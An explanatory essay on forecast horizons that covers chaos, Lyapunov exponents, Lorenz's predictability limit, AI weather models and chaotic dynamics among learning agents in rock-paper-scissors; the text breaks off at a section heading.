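# How far ahead an agent can predict in a world of other agents

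## What is a forecast horizon, and what can cut it short?

A forecast horizon is the lead time beyond which a forecast is no longer good enough to use. Lead time is the gap between making a forecast and the date it is for. The idea comes from meteorology, where Edward Lorenz, whose work opened the modern study of chaos, was writing about it in 1965. Hydrologists and ecologists later borrowed it. The horizon matters wherever people have to act before they know the outcome, as when a fishery sets next year's quota or a grain trader buys ahead of the harvest. The trader's forecast is harder to make because the price depends on other traders, most of whom are also making forecasts. Someone forecasting the behavior of animals in a food web or firms in an industry faces much the same difficulty.

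### A predictor without limits

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Pierre-Simon Laplace asked his readers to imagine an intelligence that knew, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of every thing, and could analyse all that data. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" to it, and it would know the future as well as the past. Laplace thought that astronomy gave a faint idea of such a mind. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same object, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759.

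Later writers called this intelligence Laplace's demon. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, separate its powers into three. The demon knows the true rules by which the system changes, knows the system's exact present state, and can compute any later state as fast as it likes. A real forecaster may have some of these powers but not others, and how the forecast fails depends on which are missing.

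Laplace's demon also stands outside the world it predicts. Determinism is the thesis that the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes this from predictability. It says that no intelligence that is part of a world remotely like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future. Conversely, parts of an undetermined world can be highly predictable. Nobody can say when a given radium atom will decay, but physicists know very well how much of a gram will be left in a thousand years.

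### States, models and two apprentices

The *state* of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed, while a market's state includes much more. A *model* is a rule that takes a state and returns a later one, and a *perfect model* follows exactly the same rules as the system. Someone can have a perfect model without knowing the present state precisely, as when they have flawless equations for billiard balls but only a blurred photograph of the table.

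Frigg and colleagues give the demon two apprentices to show how noisy observations and a flawed model each affect forecasts. Both can compute without limit. The Senior Apprentice has the perfect model but noisy observations, while the Freshman has noisy observations and a slightly wrong model. They forecast the density of fish in a pond week by week, where the density r is a share of the most the pond can hold. The Freshman's rule for next week's density is 4r(1 − r). The true rule is 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³). Starting from the same density, the two rules' results for the next week never differ by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

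Frigg and colleagues then took 1,024 starting densities, all compatible with the same observation, and ran each one forward under both rules. The two sets of results overlapped fairly well after two weeks and after four, but had almost nothing in common after eight. The Senior's results still gave a fair picture of where the true population might be, while the Freshman's put high probability on densities that did not occur and hardly any on the one that did. Frigg and colleagues conclude that a small error in the model is worse than a small error in the state, because a forecaster can allow for an uncertain state by running many starting points but has no comparable remedy for wrong rules.

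The pond result comes from one starting state and a rule chosen to be volatile. Frigg and colleagues give a general argument that it extends to other nonlinear models, though how soon forecasts fail depends on the model. Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Temporal horizons in forecasting* that small differences between model and system eventually ruin forecasts of much tamer systems too, even those with periodic motion. For example, if one clock gains a second a day on another, it predicts the other's time well at first, but the error grows until the prediction is no longer useful.

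The apprentices' clouds are *probability forecasts*. A *point forecast* names one outcome, such as a density of 0.62 next week, whereas a probability forecast assigns probabilities to many. Laplace described probability as relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge, and the Senior's cloud expresses both. A single outcome is not enough to judge such a forecast, since a 30 per cent chance of rain is compatible with both rain and sunshine. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, look for two properties. Calibration means that the stated probabilities agree statistically with what happens, so that it rains on about three in ten of the days with a 30 per cent forecast. Sharpness means that the forecast concentrates its probability on few outcomes, and a forecaster should make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping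 them calibrated.

### A horizon of what, and compared with what?

Ecologists have a definition of the forecast horizon that also works well in other subjects. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the lead time at which the average quality of forecasts drops below the threshold for being useful. The forecaster chooses the variable to predict, the measure of forecast quality and the threshold. The definition doesn't depend on how the model works or why it fails, so one can compare a set of equations, a neural network and an experienced forecaster's judgement on the same scale, in days or years.

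Sometimes the user of a forecast sets the threshold as a *tolerance*, the largest error that still leaves the forecast fit for its purpose. For example, Clairaut's comet rounded the sun on 13 March 1759, some weeks before the date he had predicted. Laplace counted the forecast as verified, which was correct with a tolerance of a month or so on an orbit of about 76 years. But the forecast was useless to anyone who had planned to observe the comet on one particular night in April.

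Often nobody can name a tolerance, and then the usual course is to compare the forecast with a *baseline*, the forecast one could make without current information. The long-run average for the time of year, which meteorologists call climatology, is the commonest. *Skill* is the improvement over the baseline. The WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* also allows as reference forecasts random chance and persistence, the assumption that things stay as they were last observed. Australia's weather service puts skill into a formula, in the Bureau of Meteorology's *skill score* entry:

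skill = (score of the forecast − score of the baseline) / (score of a perfect forecast − score of the baseline)

Suppose the long-run average misses the temperature by 4 degrees on a typical day and the forecast misses by 1. A perfect forecast would miss by 0, so the skill is (1 − 4)/(0 − 4), or 0.75. The forecast reaches its horizon when its skill falls to 0, where it does no better than the long-run average.

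The choice of baseline can greatly change the forecast horizon. A single weather simulation that has lost all connection with the real weather is effectively a random day from the climate record. The mean squared difference between two random days is twice the variance of the climate, while the mean squared difference between a random day and the long-run average is the variance itself. A point forecast with no information left therefore has a typical error about 1.4 times that of the long-run average, and it becomes worse than the average while it still contains some information. Measured against a random guess, the same forecast would keep a little skill until its information ran out. *Forecast Error Growth*, a guide from the European weather centre ECMWF, describes how forecast error levels off at the error of a guess. A calibrated probability forecast avoids the problem because it widens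 as it loses information, until it matches the climate record.

*The ecological forecast limit revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) uses "forecast limit" for what Petchey and colleagues call the forecast horizon, and keeps "horizon" for the whole period over which a forecast runs, which can confuse readers comparing papers. It distinguishes three limits. The absolute limit is the point where the error passes a fixed tolerance, and the relative limit is the point where the forecast no longer beats the baseline. To find the potential limit, the forecaster treats the model's own simulations as the truth and measures how far ahead the model can predict them. This usually gives an upper bound, though only for the system as the model represents it.

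Wesselkamp and colleagues also show how much the forecast horizon depends on the error tolerance. They compared simulated tree heights with the growth tables that foresters use, which sort stands into yield classes. When they allowed an error of one class, the simulation of Douglas fir was, on average, outside the tolerance from the start. When they allowed two, the same model stayed within the tolerance for all 65 simulated years for three of the five species.

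The horizon depends just as much on the quantity being forecast. Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, examined a year of forecasts by the European weather centre from 2012 and 2013, each an ensemble of 51 simulations with slightly different starting states. One quantity they examined was the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly halfway up through the mass of the atmosphere. For the value at a single place and moment in the northern hemisphere, the ensembles were more accurate than forecasts based on the climate record for about three weeks. For an eight-day average of the same field, smoothed to its broadest features, they were still more accurate at 28 days, where the data ended. The same set of forecasts can therefore have a longer horizon for a broad average than for a value at one place and moment. Similarly, a forecaster who cannot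 say whether a given day next summer will be hot may still be able to say something useful about the summer as a whole.

Point and probability forecasts also had different horizons. In the northern hemisphere, a single simulation lasted 17 days and the full ensemble 22, but in the southern hemisphere the ensemble unexpectedly had the shorter horizon, at 19 days compared with 21.5. Each kind of forecast had its own measure of error, which is one more reason to be wary of a horizon reported without its method.

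Even with the quantity, tolerance and baseline fixed, the horizon depends on when the forecast starts, so a general figure has to be an average over many starting times. Wesselkamp and colleagues simulated a single population with random variation in its growth, and forecast it with the same model that had generated it. From one starting time, the forecast lost its skill after 9 generations. Over about fifty starting times, the horizons averaged 16 generations, with a standard deviation of more than 12. Forecast quality also need not fall steadily. Petchey and colleagues mention a case in which forecasts of a population's risk of near-extinction are fairly certain for the near and distant future but poor in between, a pattern that a single horizon can't describe.

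### A trader among traders

An *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts in ways that depend on it, such as a fox, a shopkeeper or a program that trades shares. An *ecosystem of agents* is a set of many agents, living or artificial, whose actions change one another's circumstances. A hundred people playing cards against each other for money are an ecosystem, but they wouldn't be if each played patience in a separate room.

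Suppose a trader on a wheat exchange wants to forecast Friday's closing price to within one per cent. The exchange has a few hundred traders, some of them people and some programs. The state of this system includes every participant's wheat stocks, cash and intentions, as well as what is happening in the wheat fields. Five things can shorten her forecast horizon.

Her information about the present may be inexact. For example, she may know precisely how each rival decides but have stock figures that are a day old. This is the *uncertain state*. How fast such small errors grow is a separate subject.

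She may instead have an *imperfect model*. She might believe a mill buys whenever the price drops below 200, when the mill actually waits for 198 if its silos are full.

*Limited computation* would stop her, even with flawless facts and rules, if calculating Friday's price took until Saturday. Petchey and colleagues report that some ecologists suspect ecological systems are "computationally irreducible", which means that no calculation can reach the answer sooner than watching the real system.

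A weather forecaster can face all three of these problems, but not a *reaction to the forecast*, because forecasting a storm does not affect the storm. If the trader tells others that wheat will be expensive on Friday, they buy on Thursday, and the price rises a day early or not at all. Petchey and colleagues note the same feedback in conservation, where a prediction prompts an intervention that changes the outcome.

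Finally, *hidden information* can shorten the horizon. For example, a rival may have decided to sell everything on Friday morning, and nothing on the exchange shows it until the order arrives. This is a form of uncertainty about the state, but it deserves its own name because measuring prices and volumes more carefully will not remove it, and because the rival may have good reason to keep the plan secret.

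How much each of these worsens her forecast depends on more than how little she knows about it. Dietze, in *Prediction in ecology* (2017), divides the variance of a forecast into contributions from several sources: the present state, outside influences such as the weather, the model's parameters, and an allowance for what the model leaves out. To a first approximation, an uncertain input contributes its own variance multiplied by the square of the system's sensitivity to it. Knowing nothing about a farmer who sells ten sacks a year need not hurt the trader's forecast, but a slight doubt about the largest mill may spoil it. Simply adding the contributions also assumes that the errors are independent. A few hundred traders who read the same crop report on the same morning will tend to err in the same direction, so their errors do not cancel.

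## Why does a perfect model still lose track of a chaotic system?

Suppose the wheat trader has a perfect model and unlimited computing power, but her figure for one mill's stocks is off by a few sacks. Whether that matters depends on how small differences change over time. If we run the model twice, once from the true state and once from the measured one, the distance between the two runs is the forecast error.

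In many systems this error grows slowly. If engineers know where a coasting spacecraft is, and its speed to within a metre per second, their forecast of its position gets worse by at most a metre every second. If they measured the speed a million times more precisely, they could forecast a million times further ahead before the error reached the same size.

*Chaos* is deterministic behaviour that stays within bounds and in which tiny differences grow exponentially on average, meaning that they are multiplied by about the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The bounds are essential because exponential growth alone does not make a system hard to forecast. Two savings accounts with the same interest rate also drift apart exponentially, but the ratio of their balances stays the same and both are easy to forecast. In a chaotic system the difference grows inside a limited space, so it soon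 becomes as large as the system's whole range of behaviour.

### From error growth to a horizon

Call the initial error ε. In one unit of time a chaotic system multiplies a small error, on average, by a factor that mathematicians write as e^λ. The number λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average exponential rate at which small differences grow. After t units of time,

error ≈ ε × e^(λt)

The forecast reaches its horizon T when the error equals the tolerance, Δ:

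ε × e^(λT) ≈ Δ

Dividing both sides by ε and taking natural logarithms gives λT ≈ ln(Δ/ε), and therefore

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε)

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives the same formula with an extra constant multiplying the initial error. The horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so making the measurements ten times more precise adds ln(10)/λ, about 2.3/λ, however good they were already. Tolerating a prediction error ten times larger adds the same amount. Only a smaller λ would lengthen the horizon proportionally, but λ is a property of the system, so better measurement or reasoning can't change it.

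The formula holds only while the error is small, well before it levels off at the error of a guess.

Ganguly also argues that no agent can work out its own prediction horizon for every chaotic system, because this would require checking that its error stays within the tolerance from all starting states, which no general procedure can do. Ganguly only sketches a proof, and the argument is about a method that works for all systems. The horizon is easy to estimate for many particular systems.

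### One bit per step

The Freshman's rule for the fish pond is one of these. Mathematicians call it the *logistic map* and write it as x → 4x(1 − x), where x lies between 0 and 1. Suppose this time the rule describes the pond exactly and only the starting density is uncertain.

Suppose the true density is 0.1 and the measured density is 0.100001. A week later the true density is 0.36 and the forecast is 0.3600032, so the error has slightly more than tripled. The error grows by only 12 per cent in the second week, then more than triples again in the third. After five weeks it is about 53 times its original size. Each week's growth factor is the steepness of the curve 4x(1 − x) at that week's density, which is the absolute value of 4 − 8x. It is close to 4 at the two ends of the range and zero in the middle, where two neighbouring densities lead to almost the same result.

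We can find the average growth factor by changing variables. If we write x as sin²(πθ), where θ is a position on a circle and runs from 0 to 1, the double-angle formula turns the rule into one that doubles θ and keeps only the fractional part. This doubles any small error in θ at every step, from every starting point. The average growth factor is therefore 2, and λ = ln 2, or about 0.693 per step.

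With an initial error of 10⁻⁶ and a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is ln(100,000)/ln 2, or about 17 steps. If a biologist could count the fish a million times more accurately, the initial error would fall to 10⁻¹² and the horizon would rise to about 37 steps. The same improvement made the spacecraft engineers' horizon a million times longer, but it adds only about 20 weeks to the biologist's. Another millionfold improvement would add about 20 more.

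The reason is easiest to see with θ in binary, as a string of zeros and ones after the point. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole number deletes the digit that has just crossed the point. A forecaster who knows the first 20 digits of θ loses one at each step, and after 20 steps she has none left. The digits that determine the pond's density in week 21 were part of the starting state all along, but too far to the right for her to measure. (She passes the tolerance of 0.1 about three steps before she runs out, because she needs the last few digits to be that accurate.)

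Each binary digit holds one *bit* of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A system's *entropy rate* is the number of bits per step that a forecaster would need to take in to keep her knowledge of the state from getting worse. For the logistic map it is 1. A weekly record of only whether the density is above or below one half has the same statistics as a series of fair coin tosses, even though a fixed rule produces it, so the earlier entries don't help in guessing the next. A system that repeats itself has an entropy rate of zero, since there is nothing new to record after one full cycle. For a broad class of smooth systems in which errors grow in several directions, the entropy rate is the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents.

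*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical study of AI weather prediction, gives the horizon as the information in the starting state divided by the entropy rate. This is the same formula in other units, as the pond example shows. A measurement accurate to 10⁻⁶ is 100,000 times finer than a tolerance of 0.1, so the forecaster starts with 16.6 bits more than she needs. She loses one bit a week, so her forecast stays within tolerance for about 16.6 weeks.

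Studying the pond's past cannot recover all the missing digits if the observations contain any noise. Judd and Smith (2001) show in *Indistinguishable States I* that even a forecaster with a perfect model and an infinitely long record of noisy observations is left with a set of states that nobody could tell apart from the true one. They conclude that an accurate forecast has to be a probability distribution over that set, much like the Senior Apprentice's cloud of possible densities. If the observations contained no error, a finite number of readings of a single quantity would generally be enough to recover the exact state, by a theorem of Floris Takens, and Judd and Smith note that perfect forecasts for all time would follow.

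### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Pinball shows how soon atom-sized errors can matter. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, analysed an idealised version of the game to illustrate a limit that holds for any intelligence. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand at the corners of a triangle on a level, frictionless board, with neighbouring disks L = 5 cm apart. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible.

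Suppose the ball is heading for a point a distance b to one side of a disk's centre. It strikes the disk where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, with b = R sin θ, and the bounce turns its path through 2θ. Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db further to the side. It strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ), so the two balls leave the disk on paths that are 2dθ apart in direction. By the time they have crossed to the next disk, their separation is at least

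2L × dθ = 2L × db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) × db = 5 × db

because cos θ is never more than 1. Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least 5. If the player's aim is off by the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces the error is 5¹² times larger, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the next disk in the centre may miss it altogether.

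The horizon formula also shows how little better equipment helps. A launcher a thousand times less precise than the atomic one, with an error of a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, would still give between seven and eight predictable bounces. All the engineering needed to get from there to the scale of atoms gains about four more. Going further runs into Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. Heninger leaves out errors in the ball's initial velocity and in the shape of the disks, which would shorten the horizon, so 12 bounces is a generous estimate. (Professional players do much better at the real game by keeping the ball mostly where its path isn't chaotic.)

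### Errors that grow faster the smaller they are

In the pond and on the pinball board, a forecaster can reach any horizon if she can make the initial error small enough, but that error must shrink exponentially as the horizon grows. The same is true of the most famous chaotic system, a set of three equations for fluid convection. Lorenz (1963) used them in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* to show how two slightly different states can end up far apart, and found that solutions which never repeat are ordinarily unstable in this way. Lorenz (1975) stated more generally that, because perfect measurement is impossible, the predictability of anything non-periodic falls to zero as the lead time grows, whatever the method of prediction, though this result does not give the rate of the fall.

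Errors grow at different rates even within one system. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Palmer (2024) follows small rings of nearby starting states through Lorenz's 1963 equations. A ring that starts in one part of the system's range hardly grows. A ring from another part bends into a boomerang shape, and one from a third spreads so widely that no useful forecast remains. Forecasters therefore treat a wide spread within an ensemble as a warning that the present weather is hard to predict.

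The 1963 equations leave out an important feature of real weather: air moves on many scales at once. A low-pressure system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and the clouds contain small eddies. As Palmer recounts, Lorenz noted in a 1972 talk that errors in forecasts of low-pressure systems double about every three days, while errors in individual clouds double faster and those in the eddies faster still. Because all these motions affect one another, an error in the eddies spreads to the clouds and then to the whole weather system. In the talk's title, Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. In the text, reprinted in *The Butterfly Effect* (2020), he gave more importance to thunderstorms that go unnoticed between weather stations, which may spoil forecasts of the general weather pattern.

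Behind the talk was a technical paper, Lorenz (1969), *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*. It proposed that some deterministic fluids have a *finite predictability limit*, a horizon that stays finite however small the initial error is made. Palmer explains the idea with a sum. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global models, and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that observations are perfect and that such a model gives good forecasts for 7 days, after which errors from inside the boxes have spoiled them. Halving the width of the boxes confines the errors to smaller motions. But if errors in those smaller motions grow twice as fast, the gain is only half of 7 days. The next halving gains half as much again, and the horizon approaches

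7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

If the doubling time were fixed, halving the error would instead add the same number of days each time. The table compares the two cases using made-up numbers, which are the same in both cases for the first improvement.

| Number of halvings | Horizon if errors always double in 3.5 days | Horizon if each gain is half the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 7 days |
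| 1 | 10.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 2 | 14 days | 12.25 days |
| 3 | 17.5 days | 13.1 days |
| 10 | 42 days | 13.99 days |
| without end | no limit | 14 days |

The total is finite for any ratio below 1, not just one half. If each gain is r times the one before, the total is the first term divided by (1 − r). In Andrei Kolmogorov's standard theory of three-dimensional turbulence, an eddy half the size takes about 63 per cent as long to turn over, so the total would be about 2.7 times the first term. Lorenz's result holds only if the energy of the motions doesn't fall off too quickly as they get smaller. If small eddies had very little energy, they would turn slowly, the gains would stop shrinking, and the sum would have no limit. With the values he chose, the limit of prediction was about an hour for motions the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks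 for the largest patterns.

Lorenz described such a fluid as "observationally indistinguishable" from one that isn't deterministic. Laplace's demon, with exactly zero error, could still forecast it for ever, but making today's error a billion times smaller would gain almost nothing over making it a million times smaller. This makes Lorenz's 1969 claim far stronger than his 1963 one, but also less secure. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the basic equations of fluid motion, really have this property. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the simplified model in which Lorenz derived the limit is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for a distribution of energy across scales that fits it poorly.

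### Testing the two-week limit

The usual estimate of how far ahead anyone could forecast day-to-day weather is two weeks, and two different arguments lead to it. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early simulation of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and others extrapolated a limit of about two weeks from this. At that rate an error grows sevenfold in two weeks, and halving the initial error would extend the forecast by five days. Lorenz's 1969 argument implies a limit that better observations could not extend. Later simulations give somewhat higher figures. In some that represent storm clouds directly and start from almost identical states, errors level off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

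These figures come from Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, which challenges the limit itself. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind AI model, trained on past weather, that forecasts in six-hour steps. For each of 732 starting times, two per day in 2020, they searched for the starting state that would have given the best forecast. They first ran GraphCast from the recorded state and compared the result with the weather that followed. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted all the numbers slightly and ran the forecast again. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the period over which the forecast had to match the record.

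The adjusted starting states cut the average squared error at ten days by 86 per cent. The smallest reduction in any of the 732 cases was 77 per cent. For 61 of the starting times, the researchers extended the fit to 32 days. These forecasts were about as accurate at 15 days as the ordinary ones were at 5. They stayed above a common threshold for useful skill until day 27.5 and still had a detectable relation to the real weather at day 33.

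None of them was an ordinary forecast, because Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to find the starting states. They say they have no way to identify such states in real time. Similarly, watching the pond's density for 40 weeks reveals digits of the starting value that no one could have measured in week 0.

The 33 days of skill come from forecasts fitted to 32 days of later weather, so they extend only one day past the weather used to fit them. Another set, fitted to 14 days, kept an advantage over ordinary forecasts until about day 30. That is about 16 days past the weather used to fit them, which is close to the conventional limit.

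Vonich and Hakim still had a reason to think that their result bears on Lorenz's limit. GraphCast represents only broad features of the weather. If errors from clouds and eddies inevitably ruined the large-scale pattern within two weeks, no starting state should lead such a model to a month of realistic weather. They had found many starting states that did, so they suggested that small-scale errors might affect the large scales only weakly. Some of their adjustments also looked physically real. On average, the adjustments strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Separate evidence from weather balloons suggests that this circulation is too weak in the recorded states.

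The adjustments may instead have partly made up for faults in GraphCast. If an error in the starting state cancels an error in the model, the forecast improves even though its starting state is no closer to the truth. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei with a different design. The adjustments helped most at day 4, when they reduced the error by 21 per cent on average, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast on the same day, and they made some forecasts worse. Part of the shortfall may be technical, since Pangu-Weather couldn't take in all the adjusted quantities, but much of the gain seems to have been specific to GraphCast. Brunstein, Lessig and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of optimal atmospheric predictability using machine learning-based forecasting models*, had already said it was unclear how far such adjustments correspond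 to anything physical.

A follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), strengthens this doubt. Vonich and Hakim left the recorded starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. Adjusting about 90,000 numbers inside the model cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent, about as much as adjusting the starting state did for the same dates. Adjusting only 1,536 numbers still cut it by 71 per cent. The size of the improvement therefore doesn't show whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

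They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Under this rule, the new starting states on their own reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 31 per cent, compared with 79 per cent without the rule. The reduction in Pangu-Weather's error rose from 14 to 21 per cent. The improvement that both models share is more likely to come from a real correction of the starting state, though the models may also share some faults. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure their 30-day result is evidence for a longer limit, because they can't tell where meaningful agreement with the real weather ends and overfitting begins. Overfitting means adjusting so many numbers that the model matches a particular record without capturing what produced it.

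Their work shows that a model of the broad weather pattern can follow the real atmosphere for a month if someone chooses its starting state with hindsight. It doesn't show that a forecaster could do the same in advance, and it doesn't refute Lorenz's limit. GraphCast in particular is a weak test of that limit, which depends on tiny errors growing very fast. AI weather models lack this fast growth, which Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace to coarse training data in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. Vonich and Hakim could still be right that such errors matter little for the large-scale weather. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, which appeared before the follow-up, gives one reason why they might be. The adjustments may work by steering forecasts towards broad, slowly changing patterns, which have a lower entropy rate than the weather as a whole. If so, optimising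 the starting states of other models directly should give similar gains. The follow-up couldn't include this test for Pangu-Weather, because the model's published version doesn't allow the necessary calculations.

### An extra day for hurricanes

Forecasters have meanwhile made large practical gains in predicting weather well under two weeks ahead. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) describes the results of a Google DeepMind model that the US National Hurricane Center began using in 2025. The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to a paper DeepMind published in *Nature* in August 2026. This extends the prediction horizon by one day for the same error tolerance, which can matter a great deal to a town deciding whether to evacuate.

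A week before the formation of Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026, DeepMind's model indicated that a tropical cyclone might develop. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models at first had the hurricane heading for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start. One storm can't establish how good a model is, but the average results over many storms in the *Nature* paper also suggest that DeepMind's model forecasts well.

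The model can also generate 1,000 possible futures for each storm, which gives forecasters a range of tracks and strengths. Dan Brown, head of operations at the hurricane center, told AFP that individual models can still "wildly flip their tracks or intensity projections" from one run to the next. Specialists there decide which models best represent a given storm and blend their results. They also study live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure, which Brown says an algorithm does not do.

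## If you know every agent perfectly, can you predict the group?

Suppose the wheat trader learns exactly how each of her rivals decides. She can combine their rules into one program that models the whole exchange perfectly. But her errors about the exchange's present state grow at a rate that depends on how the traders affect one another. She can't find that rate by studying each trader separately, because two agents may each respond predictably to fixed surroundings and still behave chaotically when they respond to each other.

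Some of the simplest examples come from game theory, where a *game* is any situation in which each player's reward depends on what the others do.

### Two learners play rock-paper-scissors

In the children's game, rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock. Say a win earns one point, a loss costs one and a tie earns nothing. Alice and Bob play it over and over. Alice's *strategy* is the set of probabilities with which she chooses the three moves. She learns from experience, choosing a move more often if it earns more than her average and less often if it earns less. If she plays many rounds between small adjustments, the luck of single rounds averages out and her strategy follows the *replicator equation*:

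rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × [(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

Here xᵢ is the probability that Alice chooses move i, and y stands for Bob's three probabilities. A is the table of Alice's payoffs for each pair of moves, so (Ay)ᵢ is her average payoff from move i against Bob's current strategy. The last term, x·Ay, is her average payoff from her whole current mixture, so the bracket is the advantage of move i over that average. The equation multiplies this advantage by xᵢ, so for a given advantage, a move's probability changes in proportion to how often she already uses it, and a move she never uses stays at zero. Bob follows an equation of the same form with his own payoff table. Biologists use the equation to model evolution, where xᵢ is the share of a population of type i and the payoffs are reproductive success.

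Suppose first that Bob never learns, and plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against him, rock earns 0 on average, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. The ratio between any two of Alice's probabilities changes at a constant exponential rate, equal to the difference between what the two moves earn. If she starts with a third of each, she plays paper 92 per cent of the time after 10 units of time. A small error about her starting strategy eventually stops affecting the forecast, because she ends up playing paper anyway.

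If Bob learns too, Alice's move towards paper makes scissors a better choice for him. As he turns to scissors, rock becomes a better choice for her, and their strategies keep shifting in response to each other. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer simulated such pairs of learners in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002). The game has one *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In this equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time, but the learners never approached it. When ties scored zero, their strategies moved in regular loops, which a forecaster could extrapolate.

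Sato and colleagues then changed the game so that Alice gained from a tie and Bob lost. Two broadcasters would be in this position if viewers preferred one company's version whenever both showed the same kind of programme. In one set of runs, Alice gained half a point from a tie and Bob lost half a point. Bob began with his 50, 25 and 25 per cent, and Alice with rock at 50 per cent. When she began with paper at 1 per cent, the Lyapunov exponent was about 0.062 per unit of time, so a small error in either strategy doubled about every 11 units. At 4 per cent, the error doubled about every 57 units. At 5 per cent, the exponent was zero, within the accuracy of the calculation, and the motion was regular.

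A difference of one percentage point in one player's opening strategy can therefore decide whether the later play is chaotic. Sato and colleagues add that regular and chaotic paths are so finely interwoven that nobody can say in advance which kind an arbitrary starting point will produce. By the horizon formula for chaotic systems, measuring the strategies ten times more precisely extends the forecast on the fastest-diverging path by only about 37 units of time. A forecaster can still predict the long-run score well, because every path earns the players, on average over time, what they would earn at the equilibrium. Their scores do swing more widely along the way.

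Each player's strategy has only two independent numbers, since its three probabilities add up to 1. Two numbers cannot be chaotic if they change smoothly by a fixed rule that depends only on them. The two players together have four numbers, the fewest that allow this kind of chaos.

*Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) starts from two simple programs that learn only from their own rewards and don't need to know that they are in a game. Each program keeps a running score for every move, adding the latest reward and letting a fraction α of the old score fade. It then favours moves with higher scores, and the parameter β sets how strongly it favours them. When learning is slow compared with play, the strategies follow the replicator equation with an extra term for fading memory. This term makes rare moves more likely,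 which moves each player towards using all moves equally often.

This pull sometimes calms the system, but not always. Sato and Crutchfield found that the learners could reach the equilibrium in some nearly zero-sum games, where one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. The researchers held the value of a tie at 0.5 for one player and varied it from −1 to 1 for the other, with memory fading by 1 per cent per step. When the second player's value was 0.025, the strategies fell into a repeating cycle. At −0.365 they were chaotic, as they were over a significant fraction of the range.

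Whether people learn this way is a separate question. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) repeatedly paired people at random in a laboratory, and the group's mix of moves kept cycling instead of settling. *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* describes 30 sessions, each with 12 people playing 100 rounds. The groups strayed furthest from equal shares of rock, paper and scissors when a win paid little more than a tie. Evolutionary equations predict this, but the Nash equilibrium doesn't. Both experiments suggest that people don't simply settle at the equilibrium, but neither is evidence of chaos, since a forecaster can extrapolate a cycle.

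### How common is chaos among learners?

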